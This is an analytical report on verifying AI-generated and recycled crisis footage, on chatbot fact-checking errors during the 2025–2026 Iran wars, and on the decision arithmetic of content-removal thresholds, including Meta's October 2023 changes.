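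The probability that a flagged clip is synthetic is *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*), where *s* is the share of clips that are synthetic, *d* is the share of synthetic clips that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of real clips it wrongly flags. If compression lowers the detection rate to 60% and raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, the detector flags 120 synthetic clips and 160 real ones, and the probability falls to 120/280, or about 0.43. The last row below applies the best result from Liu and colleagues, 14% of fakes caught with 1% false alarms, to the same 1,000 clips.

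| Detector | Synthetic clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Flagged clip is synthetic | Unflagged clip is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% caught, 10% false alarms | 160 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 60% caught, 20% false alarms | 120 | 160 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 14% caught, 1% false alarms | 28 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The strict detector's flags are the most reliable, but a clip it doesn't flag is almost as likely to be synthetic as a clip picked at random. A platform using a strict detector shouldn't treat an unflagged video as verified.

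The share of synthetic clips is also a guess, and it can change within hours. If only 50 of the 1,000 clips were synthetic, the first detector would flag 40 of them along with 95 real ones, and the probability that a flagged clip is synthetic would drop from 0.67 to 0.30. A well-calibrated detector can therefore become badly calibrated when the mix of clips changes.

### Older footage, places and weather

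Recycled footage needs a different check, because a detector can correctly pass an old video as real. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, on the June 2025 war, estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes after a story breaks before old, unrelated videos flood the search results, and that this window is shrinking. In *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, Atkinson (2026) checked posts said to show the 2026 war and found a mixture of AI-generated material and old footage.

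An earlier copy is strong evidence that footage is not new. If a search finds the same 30 seconds of the dam on a page from 2021, nobody filmed them this evening. Finding no copy is much weaker evidence that the footage is new, because the original may have been in a private chat or on someone's phone. Alterations can also hide a match, as with the AI-edited video of the supposed war room. Similar scenes are easy to confuse, so a reviewer should accept a match only after opening the older copy and comparing the frames.

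Location checks can work even when the person who posted an image is hard to trust. A few days after the strike on Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Researchers used satellite imagery and other visual evidence to confirm where it was taken, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. In the flood example, a reviewer could compare the dam's towers, gates and access road with older satellite images. A new satellite image would probably come too late, and clouds might hide the valley.

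Weather records can help rule out a clip. The Journal, an Irish news site, discusses misleading clips, including a video said to show the raid on Caracas. In it, a thunderstorm lights up three helicopters and rising smoke. Weather records for that night can quickly test such a scene. They would help less with the dam, because after days of rain nearly every dam in the region would be under a wet, dark sky.

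A fake can pass all these checks if it starts from a real picture. Many generators can turn a photograph into a video, and Shykula and colleagues found that these fakes were harder for both people and detectors to spot. If somebody gave a generator a photo of the right dam in heavy rain, the towers, the road and the weather would all match.

### Accounts and witnesses

An account's history can reveal a motive. During the war of 2026, a video of a burning skyscraper, supposedly in Bahrain, spread widely. It was AI-generated, and accounts associated with the Iranian government had shared it to exaggerate Iran's military success, according to an Associated Press report published in The Journal, an American newspaper, as *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation*. Yet the foreign minister's photograph of the graves was authentic. A poor record is a reason to check a post carefully,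 but it can't show that a particular picture is false.

Account signals can also count against a real witness. In the invented flood, the witness closest to the dam may be a farmer who has never posted before and has no followers or profile picture. A system trained to treat new accounts as less credible would discount the farmer's post.

Multiple witnesses are usually more useful than any amount of detail about one account, but only if they are independent of each other. A thousand reposts of the dam video are still one piece of evidence. A second video showing the same water at the same moment from the opposite bank would be far harder to fake. A reading from a downstream river gauge would also help, though a deliberate release through the spillway raises the river too.

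Reliable reports of an event don't prove that every picture of it is real. After the strike on Minab, many people, including a British member of parliament, shared an image of parents leaning over body bags. Full Fact found that the image was fake, although the strike had reportedly happened. The fake image isn't evidence that nobody died, either.

In some crises, witnesses can't communicate at all. In June 2025, Israel told millions of people in Tehran to evacuate. Rigot describes warnings that were vague or inaccurate, or that arrived in the middle of the night during a communications blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time. Many Iranians distrusted the Israeli warnings by default, which put them in greater danger when the bombing was real.

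### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many users skip these checks and ask a chatbot. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers about 130,000 posts by Grok, the chatbot built into X, from the first days of the June 2025 war. Nearly half of the posts dealt with misinformation and verification.

Grok answered 312 questions about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, that had more than 6.8 million views. Before a community note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Other answers, sometimes within the same minute, denied this or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some cited lettering that wasn't in the video. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its earliest recorded appearance, and the answers improved, although some still described the footage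 as real.

Access to news didn't prevent such errors. When users asked about a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CBS News, CNN and other outlets' reports of real strikes as support for the video.

The same thing happened in 2026. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, followed Grok's answers about a video from the school in Minab. Within 24 hours, Grok linked the video to two older tragedies, in Pakistan and Kabul, then told some users that it was recent. Gemini and Grok also mistook the real photograph of the graves for pictures of disasters in Turkey or Indonesia. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) adds that Grok's answers could change with the question's wording or language, so users who ask in Persian and users who ask in English may get different accounts.

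Full Fact has run a more systematic trial since February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok and one Gemini model, for example, accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. The trial shows the kinds of errors these models make, but their frequency can't be calculated because Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked.

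OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface that doesn't match what ordinary users see. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to posts instead of the images or videos themselves, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. These objections are fair, and the results may be a poor guide to the newest models. Google also reported that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims in a later retest. But the fact-checks were online by then, so the retest couldn't show what Gemini would have answered in the first hours.

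In Full Fact's trial, several chatbots corrected their answers once they had a published article to draw on, as Grok had done with the community note. This suggests that chatbots can spread a finding quickly after people have established it, but are much less reliable before then.

Systems that search for evidence before answering have a similar problem. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how evidence changes the initial judgments of seven language models. Each model first judged a claim several times without evidence, and the researchers counted it as confident if all its answers agreed. When they then gave it evidence deliberately altered to contradict the truth, confident, correct answers survived in only 30% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. Accurate evidence corrected confident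 wrong answers in only 25% to 44% of cases.

The seven models are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026, and larger models within a family did better. But better reasoning can't make up for bad search results. In the first hour of the invented flood, a search for the dam would mostly return copies of the rumour, and a model that relied on them would confirm it. The test also allowed the models only to support or refute a claim, and the researchers excluded cases in which a model declined to answer, although that response matters a great deal in a crisis.

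### Real footage dismissed as fake

The photograph of the graves in Minab was authentic, but accounts from the Iranian diaspora opposition immediately called it AI-generated. Rigot points out that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. Now others dismissed the state's evidence in the same way, and bereaved families had to prove that their loss was real. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that in July 2026 President Trump dismissed evidence of US responsibility for the strike as "AI", even though internal Pentagon investigations had attributed it to the United States.

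The liar's dividend is researchers' term for the advantage people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines it in Sudan, where the army has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular comments under his post, 91.4% expressed distrust of his claim, and many argued that AI couldn't yet imitate the recording's overlapping voices and local jargon.

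Mohamed compared this with an actual deepfake, which used a cloned voice of the army's commander apparently discussing attacks on civilians. 82.1% of 106 comments expressed distrust of the post. The most common reason was distrust of the person who had shared it, and only about 10% of the reasons given concerned AI. Judging the post by who shared it mostly led people to the right conclusion here, but the same habit could lead them to reject a true recording.

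That seems to have happened with the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the rumour that he was dead and that any video of him was AI-generated or showed a double. Among 378 people in a survey cited by Mohamed who had seen a later video of him, just over half believed it was real, while 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. The comment samples are small and consist of the most-liked replies, so they don't represent Sudanese opinion, but the survey suggests that a false rumour of someone's death can persist even after video shows him alive.

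Visual clues can also mislead well-meaning people. Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man raising money for his family in Gaza, of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. The blanket was real, and misspelt English is common on mass-produced textiles. Chatbots also mistake real images for AI-made ones. In March 2026, Grok did this with a real photograph of a fire near Glasgow's main station (Full Fact, *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026).

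A large number of user reports calling a video AI-generated is not evidence that it is, because an organised group could file thousands of them against real footage of a massacre. A platform that publicly labels a video based on a detector alone runs a similar risk, because anyone who wants to deny the event can then quote the platform.

### Why "insufficient evidence" has to be a verdict

"False" means that the evidence contradicts a claim, while "insufficient evidence" means that it doesn't settle the matter. Grok's answer conflated the two when it wrongly placed the school video from Minab in Kabul. The answer included both a caveat that news of the attack came only from Iranian state media, with no independent verification possible, and a claim that the clip was recycled from an "old hoax". The lack of confirmation was a good reason for caution, but not evidence that the video was old.

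Zubiaga and colleagues found that even true rumours can stay unresolved for hours, so a system that can only choose between true and false has to guess in many cases. If a platform treated every unconfirmed claim as false, it would mislabel many accurate warnings when people need them most.

Chatbots can give the more careful answer, that a claim can't be verified. In June 2025, a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies, which consistently said the claim couldn't be verified. The same person had previously posted the story as an April Fool's joke. An "insufficient evidence" verdict is most useful when it comes with facts like this one. Systems also shouldn't use the verdict to avoid the work of checking, because one that always gave it would avoid errors without helping anyone.

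It works best when reviewers apply it to each question separately. In the invented case, the record for the dam video at twenty past nine might look like this:

| Question | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the footage real? | No watermark; a detector flags the clip, but the file is heavily compressed | Insufficient evidence |
| Does it show the named dam? | The towers and the access road match older satellite images | Supported |
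| Is it from this evening? | No older copy found; the rain fits, but it has rained for days | Insufficient evidence |
| Is the dam failing? | No second video; the operator hasn't answered the phone | Insufficient evidence |

Each open verdict should come with the name of someone who could settle it and a time for the next check. For the last row, that person could be the engineer on duty at the dam, or a police officer on the first bridge downstream who can see how fast the river is rising.

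## Comparing the cost of wrongful removal with the cost of spread

At twenty past nine, three of the four questions about the invented dam video are still open, but the platform has to choose between leaving the post alone and acting on it. It can compare its options by estimating how likely each is to be a mistake and how much harm that mistake would do.

### A threshold for removal

Let *p* be the probability that a post is a harmful falsehood, *R* the cost of removing a true post and *S* the cost of leaving a false one up. Removing the post is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected loss from removal is (1 − *p*)*R*. Leaving it up is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected loss from that is *pS*. The platform should remove the post when

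(1 − *p*)*R* < *pS*, or equivalently *p* > *R*/(*R* + *S*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a wrongful retention, it is 0.9. Any confidence threshold therefore implies a ratio. When Meta lowered one of its thresholds from 80% to 25% in October 2023, for example, it acted as if a wrongful removal had gone from four times as bad as a wrongful retention to a third as bad.

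For the hypothetical dam video, suppose the platform estimates a probability *p* of 2/3 that the warning is false, whether or not the clip is real. This is different from the probability that a clip flagged by the better detector is synthetic, which is also 2/3.

Suppose also that each view of a false warning causes 1 unit of harm and each lost view of a true warning causes 3. The second harm is greater because a person who misses a true warning may be asleep when the water arrives, whereas a person who believes a false one makes a dangerous and pointless drive. The threshold for removal is then a 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 probability that the warning is false. The platform thinks the warning is twice as likely to be false as true, a probability of about 0.67, so it shouldn't remove the video. The expected harm per view is 0.67 if it leaves the video up and 1.0 if it removes it.

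The rule assumes that the platform's probabilities are calibrated, that it knows the costs and that it can only remove the post or leave it alone. All three assumptions are doubtful in a crisis.

Poor calibration can lead to large losses. Suppose the software gives the dam video a score of 0.8, but only 43% of posts with that score are false. The score is above the 0.75 threshold, so the platform removes the video, at an expected loss of 1.71 per view. The expected loss from leaving it up would have been 0.43, about a quarter as much.

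The costs are even harder to estimate. If the only road out of the valley is already under water, a false warning could kill people, and *S* might be 10 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to 3/13, or about 0.23. With *p* at 2/3, removal is clearly better, with an expected cost of 1.0 per view, compared with 6.67 for leaving the video up. The two options have equal expected costs when *S* is 1.5, so two sensible people who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about removal if one puts *S* above 1.5 and the other below it. The costs also differ between viewers, because a warning is worth a great deal to a family below the dam and almost nothing to someone on another continent.

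Some critics doubt that such costs can be compared. Douek's law review article *Governing Online Speech* (2021) quotes the American judge Antonin Scalia, who likened balancing of this kind to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Douek considers the objection overstated, because the alternatives to balancing are less certain than they look and anyone who writes rules for speech has to weigh interests. The formula doesn't solve the problem, but it makes people state the ratio they are using, so that others can challenge it.

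### Adding a label

A platform can also label the video as unconfirmed. Suppose a label reduces the harm of a false warning by 40%, because some people wait for confirmation, and reduces the value of a true warning by 10%, because a few people don't act on it. Both figures are assumptions, not results from experiments on labels.

| Action | Loss if the warning is false | Loss if it is true | Expected loss per view, *S* = 1 | Expected loss per view, *S* = 10 |
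|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | *S* | 0 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Label | 0.6*S* | 0.1*R* | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| Remove | 0 | *R* | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Labelling is the best choice when *S* = 1, but removal is better when *S* = 10 because even a labelled fake would do too much damage.

The label replaces the single threshold with two. With *R* = 3 and *S* = 1, the platform should leave the video alone if *p* is below 0.43, label it between 0.43 and 0.82, and remove it above 0.82. The platform therefore acts on weaker evidence than before but needs stronger evidence to remove the video. If heavy compression makes the detector less reliable and *p* drops to 0.43, as in the weaker detector example, labelling the video and leaving it alone cost the same.

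The result depends on how people respond to the label. At *p* = 2/3, if the label reduced the value of a true warning by more than about 27%, the platform would do better to leave the video alone.

### What a later verdict is worth

So far, the platform has made one decision and kept to it. Now suppose it gets a correct verdict after 100,000 people have seen the video, or would have seen it if it had stayed up, and another 300,000 views are still to come. After the verdict, the platform removes a false warning or shows a true one without a label, so no further losses arise. With *S* = 1 and *R* = 3, the expected totals are:

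| Policy | Views before any correction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Label, then correct | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Leave up, then correct | 100,000 | about 67,000 |
| Remove, then restore if true | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Label and never revisit | 400,000 | 200,000 |

Revisiting the decision matters more here than choosing the right first measure. Removal is the worst first measure, but if the platform corrects it in time, the loss is half that of a label that nobody revisits. A faster verdict also reduces the expected loss. While the label is on, each additional thousand views before the verdict adds 500 to that loss, so a phone call that brings the verdict forward by 20,000 views reduces it by 10,000.

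The table probably underestimates the loss from removal, because it assumes that a restored video gets all of its remaining 300,000 views. If only half of those views happen because users have moved on, removing and restoring the video loses 250,000 views, more than the forgotten label does. A restored warning may also come too late, as it would if the dam gave way at ten and the platform restored the video at eleven.

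### How quickly posts find their audience

In the example, a quarter of the views come before the verdict. Real posts can get most of their views long before a platform acts.

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) measured this on Facebook around 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the US Capitol. They analysed over two million posts that 2,551 American news sources published between mid-December and mid-January, and found that 10,811 had disappeared. Facebook doesn't reveal when it removes a post, so they worked out the approximate times from daily snapshots. They used surviving posts from the same pages to estimate how many more likes, comments and shares each missing post would have attracted.

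In the weeks before the riot, posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. The median removed post was last seen online 21 hours after publication, and removals prevented only about 21% of the expected engagement. During the week of the riot, they prevented 26%.

On 12 January, after a policy change, Facebook began to remove many older posts. For posts that disappeared in this period more than 30 hours after publication, removal prevented less than 1% of the expected engagement, though it may still have made the posts harder to find or quote.

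Of the 3,843 posts removed in the weeks before the riot, 61 had gone viral, and these attracted 45% of the engagement with removed posts. They stayed up about three hours longer than the median removed post. Removing a viral post prevented about 7,300 interactions on average, compared with about 150 for an ordinary one.

The study's daily snapshots miss many posts that Facebook removed within hours, which makes Facebook look slower than it was. They also can't show which posts it blocked at upload or showed to fewer people. Some publishers deleted their own posts, although the researchers give good reasons to think that Facebook was responsible for most removals. But a post could have stayed up for almost a day after the last snapshot that included it, so the removals the study did catch probably prevented less than it estimates.

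If the invented dam video followed the same pattern and the verdict came after 21 hours, the video would already have had about 315,000 of its 400,000 views. Labelling and then correcting would cost about 158,000, not much less than the 200,000 for a label that nobody revisits. The comparison is rough because it uses likes, comments and shares as a stand-in for views.

### How long illegal posts stay up

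Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, examined a much wider range of removals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. Using the 2024 records for posts that five platforms removed as illegal, the researchers calculated the number of days between each post and the decision to remove it. They fitted a curve to each platform's delays, assuming that a constant share of the remaining posts is removed each day.

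| Platform | Records | Expected takedown delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These estimates are optimistic, since some posts stayed up much longer than the curves predict. They also don't show how each platform would handle a crisis, because the records cover routine moderation and about 92% of YouTube's concern copyright. An old video may come down for copyright years after it was posted because the owner has only just noticed it. For hate speech, YouTube's expected delay was 12 days and TikTok's was 10.

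Truong and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, with links based on real Twitter data, to find out how much these delays matter. Simulated users posted and reshared messages, a small share of them illegal, and the platform removed each illegal message with a fixed probability at every step. They varied this probability to produce average delays from two hours to about two years and compared the results with a network with no removals.

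When the average delay was below nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in users' feeds, the number of times users saw it and the number of users who saw it by about 95% to 100%. With an average delay of one day, views and viewers fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount in circulation. All five platforms had expected delays of well over a day.

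The 60% looks inconsistent with the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues found for removals at around the same age. Part of the gap probably comes from variation in the delays. In the simulation, an average delay of one day includes many posts removed within a few hours, and these early removals prevent most of the exposure. The Facebook snapshots tended to miss such removals. The simulation also covers only posts that users see through accounts they follow, and it assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones. If illegal posts are more appealing, as they may well be during a riot, slow removal would be less effective than in the simulation.

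The nine-hour figure is an average from a model, and many false warnings do their harm in the first hour, so nine hours is not a safe deadline for crisis moderation. The finding that the benefit of removal falls steeply within the first day is more dependable.

Faster handling of reports would solve only part of the problem. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms already report a median time of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. Much of the long delay must therefore come before anyone reports or detects the post, and a legal deadline that starts with the notice can't shorten that period.

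The simulation also counts only the benefits of removal. It contains no true posts that the platform mistakes for illegal ones, so the best policy in it is to immediately remove every flagged post. A platform can use the study to estimate how much spread a faster removal would prevent, but not to estimate *R*. Truong and colleagues recognise this in advising platforms to remove only obvious cases immediately and to reduce the visibility of others while reviewers assess them.

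### Reduced reach as a way to buy time

Goldstein and colleagues also suggest that Facebook slow the spread of posts by recommending new ones more gradually, or by having people review posts that are likely to go viral before they do.

The simple arithmetic offers no support for this. Suppose the platform shows the invented dam video to a fraction *q* of its normal audience. The expected loss per normal view is then

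*q* × *pS* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)*R*.

This is a weighted average of the losses from leaving the video up and removing it. With *S* = 1 and *R* = 3, halving the audience gives a loss of 0.83, midway between 0.67 and 1.0. A weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of the two losses, so reduced reach is never the best choice as long as every view counts the same.

Limiting the video's reach until the verdict can change the harm from a wrong decision. If the platform halves the reach, 50,000 people see the video in that time instead of 100,000. If the warning is false, this prevents half the harm. If it is true, the platform can show it to the other 50,000 afterwards, and the harm depends on how much less useful the delay has made it to them. At *p* = 2/3, reducing reach is better than leaving the video up if a delayed view keeps more than a third of its value. That might be true of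 a video about damage from last week's flood, but is much less likely for a warning to leave tonight.

This argument has a gap. If delayed views keep most of their value, hiding the video completely until the verdict would gain even more time. To justify showing it to half the audience, the platform needs a reason to value the first views more than the rest. One may be that people pass warnings on. If the first half of the audience alerts their neighbours, halving the reach before the verdict might lose only 20% of a true warning's value. The expected loss would then be about 53,000 if the suppressed views never return, compared with 67,000 for leaving the video up and 100,000 for removing it. Labelling the video as well would reduce the loss to 48,000, slightly below the 50,000 for the label alone.

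There are other possible reasons. The harm from panic can grow faster than the audience, since a town may easily handle a hundred extra cars while a thousand block the bridge. Some viewers may also supply evidence, such as a farmer who replies that the dam is still standing, but only if they can see the video. A platform could even keep showing the video to people below the dam while it stops recommending it elsewhere, where viewers have little use for the warning but can still spread it if it is false.

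### Necessity and proportionality

The formula treats the two mistakes alike once somebody has set their costs. International human rights law, by contrast, puts the burden of justification on whoever restricts speech. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains when a state may limit that freedom. Any restriction needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, such as protecting public order or the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that it can achieve its aim, is the least intrusive way to do so, and is in proportion to the interest it protects. The state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat.

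The covenant binds states, but Meta has committed to UN principles on business and human rights, and the Oversight Board uses the same test to review its decisions. In March 2026, the Board applied it to the fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa from the war of June 2025. The video exaggerated an Iranian attack and had more than 700,000 views. The Board said that misleading people is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression. It found the video unlikely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, so it did not call for removal. It decided that Meta should have given the video a "High Risk AI" label, which would have been much less intrusive.

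Some Board members thought a label was not enough and wanted Meta to reduce the reach of deceptive wartime videos as well. They argued that these videos can do serious harm without causing imminent violence, for example by depriving people of the information they need to hold governments to account. They disagreed with their colleagues about which harms belong in *S*.

The dam video is more closely connected to physical harm than the Haifa video, so the human rights test would allow the platform to act, but only with the mildest measure that works. When *S* = 1, that measure is the label, which is also the least harmful option in the table.

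The test and the formula can still disagree. If *S* is 2.3, removal has a cost of 1.00 per view and the label 1.02. The formula slightly favours removal, but the test would normally favour the label, because a 2% difference is a poor reason for the harsher measure. If *S* is 10, a label leaves 60% of the harm from a false warning in place, so the platform could argue that only removal protects people. But it would need specific evidence about this video and this road, beyond a detector's flag and a probability of two in three.

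### Rules choose their errors

A large platform cannot carefully justify its decision on every post. Douek argues that platforms make so many decisions that some will be wrong under any rule. The useful questions are how many errors are acceptable and which kind to prefer.

Suppose 300 posts resemble the dam video, each with a two-thirds chance of being false. Removing them all would take down about 100 true warnings, while leaving them all up would keep about 200 false ones online. With better evidence, the platform could tell some of the true posts from the false ones. Until then, any removal rule will take down some true posts, leave up some false ones, or both.

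American free speech law strongly favors avoiding wrongful restrictions. Douek cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who describes how courts prefer to err on the side of not discouraging speech, and John Hart Ely, who concluded that wrongful restrictions "are not to be tolerated". This preference makes *R* so much larger than *S* in the formula that the threshold approaches 1. Adrian Vermeule argues instead for weighing the risks on all sides, and Douek agrees. For the dam video, a threshold close to 1 would protect every true warning but leave the platform almost unable to act on a false one.

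Many public complaints about moderation ignore the trade-off between removing legitimate posts and letting harmful ones spread. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop profiteering during the pandemic. Its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers continued to advertise. Newspapers reported both failures, but as Douek says, a ban on this scale will always produce some of each. Outsiders would have needed to know the error rates to judge whether Facebook had struck a sensible balance.

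Short legal deadlines also push platforms toward wrongful removal, although lawmakers rarely say so. Suppose a law fines the platform the equivalent of 5 per view for leaving a false warning up, but nothing for removing a true one. For the platform, *S* rises from 1 to 6, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 3/9, or 0.33. The platform would now remove the dam video, although the harm each error would do to people in the valley hasn't changed. According to Truong and colleagues, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with deadlines of this kind, partly because they left platforms no time to wait for a judge.

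Douek acknowledges that accepting errors is risky because companies can use them as an excuse. In August 2020, Mark Zuckerberg blamed an "operational mistake" for Facebook's failure to remove a militia's page that called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. It later emerged that users had reported the page's event 455 times, two-thirds of all reports about events that day, so the failure was not just bad luck.

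Douek also doubts that platforms have the competence or the legitimacy to decide how much each error should count. This is probably the weakest point of the approach in a crisis. Local emergency services know things that an engineer in California doesn't, such as whether the road below the dam floods before the houses do. A platform could ask them before the rainy season how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed warning. Their answer would be a better ratio than the illustrative 3 to 1, though the platform would still need a safeguard against officials with something to hide.

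### The case for erring towards safety

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) is unusually explicit about which error the company preferred when the pandemic reduced the number of people who could review videos. YouTube could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle and miss some harmful videos, or let its software remove more videos without human review and take down some harmless ones. It chose the second. Removals more than doubled from one quarter to the next. They more than tripled for suspected violent extremism and content that might endanger children, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

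Mistakes rose as well. Half of all appeals succeeded, up from 25% in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so successful appeals were less than 1.5% of all removed videos. The true error rate could be far higher, because many people never appeal. YouTube doesn't say how much harm the additional removals prevented, so we can't tell from its figures whether they were worth the additional mistakes.

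The company did reduce the harm from its mistakes by mostly withholding strikes when software had removed a video without human review, and by assigning extra staff to appeals. Both measures lower *R*, which makes a lower threshold easier to defend. They work best for videos that keep their value, such as cooking videos. A flood warning is much less useful when it is restored a week later.

The dam video also shows that safety doesn't always favour removal, since taking down a true warning is dangerous too. Suppose a second invented post that evening claims to come from the fire brigade and says that the dam is safe and everyone can go home. If it is false, people return to a valley that may flood, so *S* might be 10. If it is true, removing it keeps them in a sports hall for a few more hours, so *R* might be 1. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 0.09. With a 20% chance that the message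 is false, the expected harm per view is 0.8 for removal, 2.0 for leaving it up and about 1.3 for a label with the same effects as before. A platform that wants to protect people in the valley should therefore remove the all-clear at a 20% chance of being false, but keep the warning up, with a label, at 67%.

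## Setting removal thresholds, and what happened when they were lowered

A platform sets one removal threshold for each rule because it can't work out a separate one for every post, and its software applies that threshold to everything it scores. Lowering the threshold in a crisis removes more harmful posts, but also more legitimate ones. Meta lowered its thresholds in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel. The decision is unusually well documented, although the most important figures are still missing.

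### What a lower threshold does to both errors

Suppose people in the invented flood start calling for attacks on supposed looters. A classifier scores 10,000 posts against a rule on incitement, and 700 of them break it. If the scores are well calibrated, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Wrongful retentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 20 | 520 |
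| 0.40 | 500 | 140 | 340 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 490 | 190 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.40 removes 180 more posts that break the rule, along with 120 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.25 removes another 150 that break the rule and another 350 harmless ones. The second cut removes a higher share of harmless posts because the extra posts have lower scores and so are less likely to break the rule. Among posts that score exactly 0.25, three are harmless for every one that breaks the rule.

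On an ordinary day, human reviewers can check many of the posts that score just below the removal threshold. When the queue gets too long, they can't reach those posts in time, and the platform has to remove them automatically or leave them up. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a valid argument for lowering the threshold, though it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### Why a score changes its meaning

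The calibration assumed in the table also becomes unreliable in a crisis. Classifiers are trained on older posts, and a war or flood brings images they have rarely seen and words that have taken on new meanings.

Meta had this vocabulary problem in May 2021, during an outbreak of violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories. A worker at one of its contractors copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, though people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) described the error in a 2022 review commissioned by Meta. A classifier can make the same mistake if a word appears in its training data mostly next to the name of an armed group.

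People's reasons for posting also change, which may matter even more. In wartime, many more users share pictures of the dead to condemn the killing or document it. A classifier that relies mainly on visible blood will give their posts the same score as posts by people gloating over the deaths.

Suppose that of 100 posts with a score of 0.8, 80 break a rule on graphic violence and 20 are legitimate. If a war doubles the number of violating posts and multiplies the legitimate ones by ten, 160 violating posts and 200 legitimate ones will have that score, and the probability that such a post breaks the rule falls to 0.44. For posts with a score of 0.25, the probability falls to about 0.06. A platform that lowered its threshold to 0.25 would then remove about 15 legitimate posts for every violating one among posts scoring close to 0.25, when it expected to remove three.

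The drift can also go the other way, as could well happen with hate speech after a terrorist attack. If the violating posts multiply by ten and the legitimate ones only double, a post with a score of 0.25 has a probability of about 0.63 of violating the rule, and lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.44 would just keep the old standard. So the same crisis may require a lower threshold under one rule and a higher one under another, and the only way to find out is to have people check a sample.

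### Meta's response in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led attacks on Israel from Gaza that killed an estimated 1,200 people, and the attackers took about 240 hostages. Israel immediately began a military campaign in Gaza. Meta designated the attacks as terrorism, which meant removing praise for them, any footage filmed by the perpetrators, and footage filmed by others that showed the moment visible victims were attacked. In the first three days, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in Hebrew or Arabic, according to *Meta takes steps to remove Hamas-related disinformation*, a Reuters report in L'Orient Today.

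Meta lowered the confidence thresholds for automatic removal under its policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta was responding to an exceptional surge in violent content and chose to put safety first, accepting more mistaken removals. The Board's decision doesn't give the old or new thresholds.

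The figures people usually quote, 80% and 25%, belong to a different measure, the hiding of comments. They come from a Wall Street Journal investigation of Meta, and the American senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) relays the findings in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its systems were 80% certain that it broke the rules. After the attack, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% across a swath of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for comments by users in the Palestinian territories. Access Now's *It's not a glitch* takes the same three figures from the investigation, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

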